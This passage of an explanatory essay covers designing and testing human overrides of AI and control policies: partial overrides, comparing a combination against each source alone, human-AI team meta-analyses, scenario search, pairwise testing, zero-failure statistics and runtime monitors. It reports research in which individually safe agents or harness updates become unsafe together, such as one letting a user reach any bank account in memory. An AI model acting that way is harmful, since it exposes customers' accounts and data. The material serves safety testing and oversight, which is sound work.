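People are also more willing to intervene when overrides are cheap. Suppose that deleting the original database by mistake would cost the company £100,000. If the only available override cancels the migration and wastes £5,000 of work, a supervisor who weighs the costs will use it only when the chance of a mistake is above 5%. If the supervisor can instead block only the deletion, and storing the database a little longer costs £50, a vague suspicion is enough to justify the override, because the chance of a mistake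 only has to be above 0.05%.

The figures are invented, and real supervisors don't calculate like this, but they do have a reason to wait and see when they know that intervening will throw away a day's work and that they will have to justify the intervention if nothing turns out to be wrong. Passi and Singh make a compatible argument for deliberate points of friction, where people can question an agent's work or redirect it before small errors grow.

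A designer can get most of this benefit by offering partial overrides only where they are safe. If a supervisor tries to block the copy, software that tracks the dependencies can show that the redirect and the deletion will stop too. It can also offer "keep the original" as a single choice that needs no other changes. If the supervisor edits a step, the software can list the later steps that use the result and freeze them until the agent or a person has checked them against the new version. The supervisor can then change one part of the plan without having to remember all of it.

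## Testing a combination before relying on it

Software that tracks the dependencies in a plan can prevent many bad partial overrides, but most systems also contain interactions that nobody has written down. A designer has to test the policy and the override together to find those interactions.

### Why two clean test records aren't enough

A controller running alone reaches only the states that its own decisions lead to. In its own tests, the braking controller starts braking 45 metres from the barrier, so by 30 metres it has slowed the car to about 16 metres per second. The late handover gave it a car still travelling at 20 metres per second 30 metres from the barrier, and more tests of the braking controller alone wouldn't include that case.

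*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that testing agents separately can miss a danger that appears only when they are combined. The proof uses one software agent that never asks to run a program and another that halts immediately when it is alone, so each is safe on every input on its own. If their index numbers match, the pair asks to run a dangerous program. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result for abilities that are harmful only in combination, as when one agent can read customers' records and another can send email.

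These proofs don't show how often such failures occur in practice. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* for an AI agent whose memory, instructions and tools are updated as it works. They ran each request with neither of two updates, with each update alone and with both, and kept only the cases where the first three runs were safe. With both updates, the agent became unsafe in 22 of 157 cases on banking tasks (14%), 19 of 1,243 on a broader set of tasks (1.5%) and 2 of 11 on a third set. In their example, one update lets Bob use any bank account in the agent's memory, and another adds an account to that memory, which Bob can then use.

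This is good evidence for the strong claim, because the team tested each update alone. The rates may not apply to overrides, since the experiment combined updates and used only one language model.

### Three baselines

A test should run the policy alone, the override alone and the combination in the same scenarios. If a simulator can replay a scenario exactly, one case in which the policy and the override each finish safely alone but the combination crashes is enough to establish the strong claim for that scenario. With people or physical machines, no two runs are identical, so the designer has to compare failure rates.

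Many studies don't compare the combination with the AI working alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 evaluations, found positive results in 86% of them, but the comparison was with people working without AI, so it can't show whether the AI would have done better alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, including only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It used Hedges' g, which is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A follow-up on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), reported 1,955 results from 420 papers.

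| The human and AI team compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The worse of the two alone | +1.14 | – |

The first row supports the weak claim, because the team did worse on average than its better member. The last row tests the strong claim, and the average result goes clearly against it. The 2024 paper says in its discussion that teams did worse than "either the human alone or the AI alone", which is easy to misread as the strong claim.

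One experiment in the 2024 analysis shows that the result can depend on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 69%. At identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Across all the experiments, teams did better than the person alone when the person was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

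The 2026 comparison with the better member is less reliable than the size of the follow-up suggests, because only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, included AI working alone. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and humans checked only a small part of their work.

Other research suggests that the shortfall is avoidable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. Human–AI teams tended to beat their better member when people received explanations from the AI and feedback on whether their decisions were right. This pattern comes from comparing studies rather than from an experiment that varied feedback. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*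 describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than people or AI systems alone, because people and AI systems made different mistakes.

All of this evidence is about performance, mostly on tasks such as classifying images or making decisions. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results therefore don't show whether averaging two steering commands is safe.

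### Scenarios in which the sources disagree

If two sources propose nearly the same action, combining them changes very little. The sources nearly agree in most randomly chosen scenarios, so a designer should deliberately look for scenarios where they disagree.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, did this with a search algorithm called MAP-Elites. To test a robot arm that blended its commands with a simulated person's, they proceeded as follows:

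1. They generated random positions for a goal and an obstacle, and random errors in the person's steering.
2. They sorted the scenarios into a grid by the sideways distance between goal and obstacle, the size of the steering errors, and whether the arm collided.
3. In each cell of the grid, they kept the scenario in which the arm took longest.
4. They made small random changes to the kept scenarios, ran the new versions and updated the grid.

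With 60% of the weight on the robot, the search found collisions even when the simulated person steered almost perfectly. In some, the person's path and the robot's path each avoided collisions but passed the obstacle on opposite sides. This is direct evidence for the strong claim, although a search for failures can't show how common they are. In a related test of a different shared-control method, MAP-Elites filled 63% of the grid with 10,000 scenarios, while random sampling filled 22%. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023) later applied a search of this kind to policy blending without retuning it.

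An easier option for a designer with recordings from real use is to feed them to both sources and pick out the moments where their proposals differ most. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) tried this with two image classifiers. The classifiers disagreed on 23% of the images, and those images contained 58% of the main classifier's mistakes. A random sample of the same size would have contained about 23% of them.

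The other 42% were mistakes that both classifiers made in the same way. A test set should therefore include some random scenarios as well.

The designer should compare whole predicted paths where possible, because plans to pass an obstacle on the left and on the right may differ by only a few degrees of steering while the obstacle is still far away. The search should also include recordings of the combination, since recordings of each source alone leave out states that only the combination reaches. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing agents together in the configuration they will operate in, and over many rounds because some failures take time to build up.

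### What to vary

In each scenario, the designer should vary the blending weight, the moment of handover and the set of controls that the override takes.

Testing only widely spaced weights can miss a narrow unsafe range. When the corridor plans pass 10 metres to either side, only weights between 0.45 and 0.55 cause a crash, so tests at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 would find no crashes.

Tests need to vary the moment of handover in even finer steps. If the steering controller hands the car to the braking controller 41 metres from the barrier, the car stops a metre short. If the handover happens a tenth of a second later, at 39 metres, the car hits the barrier at about 3 metres per second.

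The number of possible partial overrides grows quickly. If each of n controls can belong to either the policy or the override, there are 2ⁿ possible divisions, which is 8 for three controls and 1,024 for ten. Pairwise testing reduces the work by requiring only that every pair of controls appears in all four possible divisions. For three controls, four tests are enough:

| Test | Steering | Accelerator | Brakes |
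|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy | Policy | Policy |
| 2 | Policy | Override | Override |
| 3 | Override | Policy | Override |
| 4 | Override | Override | Policy |

Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give the same design for testing software with different operating systems, processors and network protocols. The saving is much larger with more controls. For ten controls, six tests are enough. The first gives every control to the policy. Each control then goes to the override in three of the other five tests, with a different three for each control. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests from five. (Each "test" here is a division of the controls, which the designer still has to run in many scenarios.)

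Pairwise testing can miss failures that depend on three or more controls. The four tests above don't include overriding the accelerator alone, which is what the driver in Key Largo did. They also leave out overriding only the steering, only the brakes, or everything at once. These overrides are likely, so a designer should test them too. For ten controls, that brings the total to 17 tests.

According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, one or two factors cause most software failures, and six or fewer cause nearly all of them. In one web server that Kuhn and colleagues describe, a single factor caused about 40% of failures and a pair caused another 30%. Learned policies may interact in more complicated ways than ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues found 18 cases in which three updates together were unsafe although every single update and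 every pair was safe, so testing all pairs would have missed them. Testing every set of three is still practical for ten controls, because twelve well-chosen tests can cover them all.

### Reading the result

A test with no failures doesn't show that the risk is zero. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1−p)ⁿ. For 300 runs, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 1% is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons estimate this limit as 3/n when they have seen no failures in more than 30 cases. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

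The runs also have to be independent. Replaying one scenario 300 times in a simulator with no randomness counts as one run. The limit applies only to the conditions tested, so 300 clean runs in daylight are not evidence about driving at night.

A combination can have a low overall failure rate and still fail often when its sources disagree. Suppose the two sources disagree about which way to pass an obstacle in one run out of 1,000, and the combination crashes in half of those runs. The overall risk is 0.05%, so a fleet that makes 100,000 runs a month would have about 50 crashes in that time. Yet 300 random runs have an 86% chance of containing no crash. If the designer instead tests 300 scenarios in which the sources disagree, about 150 will end in a crash.

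The designer should report the failure rate during disagreement separately from how often disagreement occurs. If d is the share of runs with a disagreement, the overall risk is

R = d × (risk during disagreement) + (1−d) × (risk during agreement).

This can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If 300 disagreement runs produce no failures and d is one in 1,000, the first term is at most about 1 in 100,000. Random testing would need about 300,000 clean runs to establish the same limit. But the calculation depends on an accurate estimate of d and on chosen scenarios that resemble the disagreements that occur in real use. If d rises tenfold in a new city, the first term also rises tenfold.

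Small differences between the three baselines can also arise by chance. Suppose each source alone has no crashes in 300 runs and the combination has two in 300. If all three had the same risk, both crashes would still fall among the combination's runs about one time in nine. Four crashes, all in the combination's runs, would be much stronger evidence that it is riskier than either source alone, because that would happen by chance only about one time in 81.

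### Signs to monitor in use

Conditions change after testing, so the system should keep measuring how its two sources interact.

| Sign | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Growing disagreement | The average distance between the two proposed paths, compared with its value in testing |
| Commands that cancel | The size of the blended command, divided by the weighted average of the two commands' sizes |
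| Repeated handovers | The shortest time between handovers, and the largest number in any ten seconds |
| States neither source has met before | The distance from the current state to the nearest one in either source's own test records |

The cancellation measure is 1 when the commands point the same way and 0 when they cancel completely. For the person who pushed back at full speed against a policy at 60%, it is 0.25, because an equal blend gives 20% and the average size of the two commands is 80%. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that cancellation could leave a robot arm stuck at the wrong bottle while the simulated person kept steering towards the right one. A real user could have freed it only by pushing much harder.

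An unfamiliar state can be the earliest sign of trouble. In the corridor example, neither plan would have put the robot on the centre line just in front of the obstacle.

Alarms based on these signs can be wrong most of the time, even if the monitor looks accurate in tests. Fridman and colleagues compared the steering of Tesla's Autopilot with that of a separate neural network. Disagreement between the two systems predicted with 90.4% accuracy whether Autopilot would disengage within five seconds, but half of the test periods came from just before a disengagement. Suppose that in ordinary driving only 20 of every 1,000 one-second periods come just before a disengagement, and that the monitor misses about 9.6% of those and raises a false alarm in about 9.6% of the rest. It would raise 18 correct alarms and 94 false ones. Drivers would soon ignore such an alarm, although it would still be useful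 for choosing which recordings to review.

A narrower check can reduce the interruptions. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that runs only when an action brings updates together, and checks whether the combination is dangerous before the action takes effect. It checked between 20% and 34% of the agent's proposed actions and reduced the rate of combined failures to at most 1.27% on all three sets of tasks.

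Each alarm needs a response that the designer has already tested, such as giving one source full control, and the alarm has to come early enough for that response to work.
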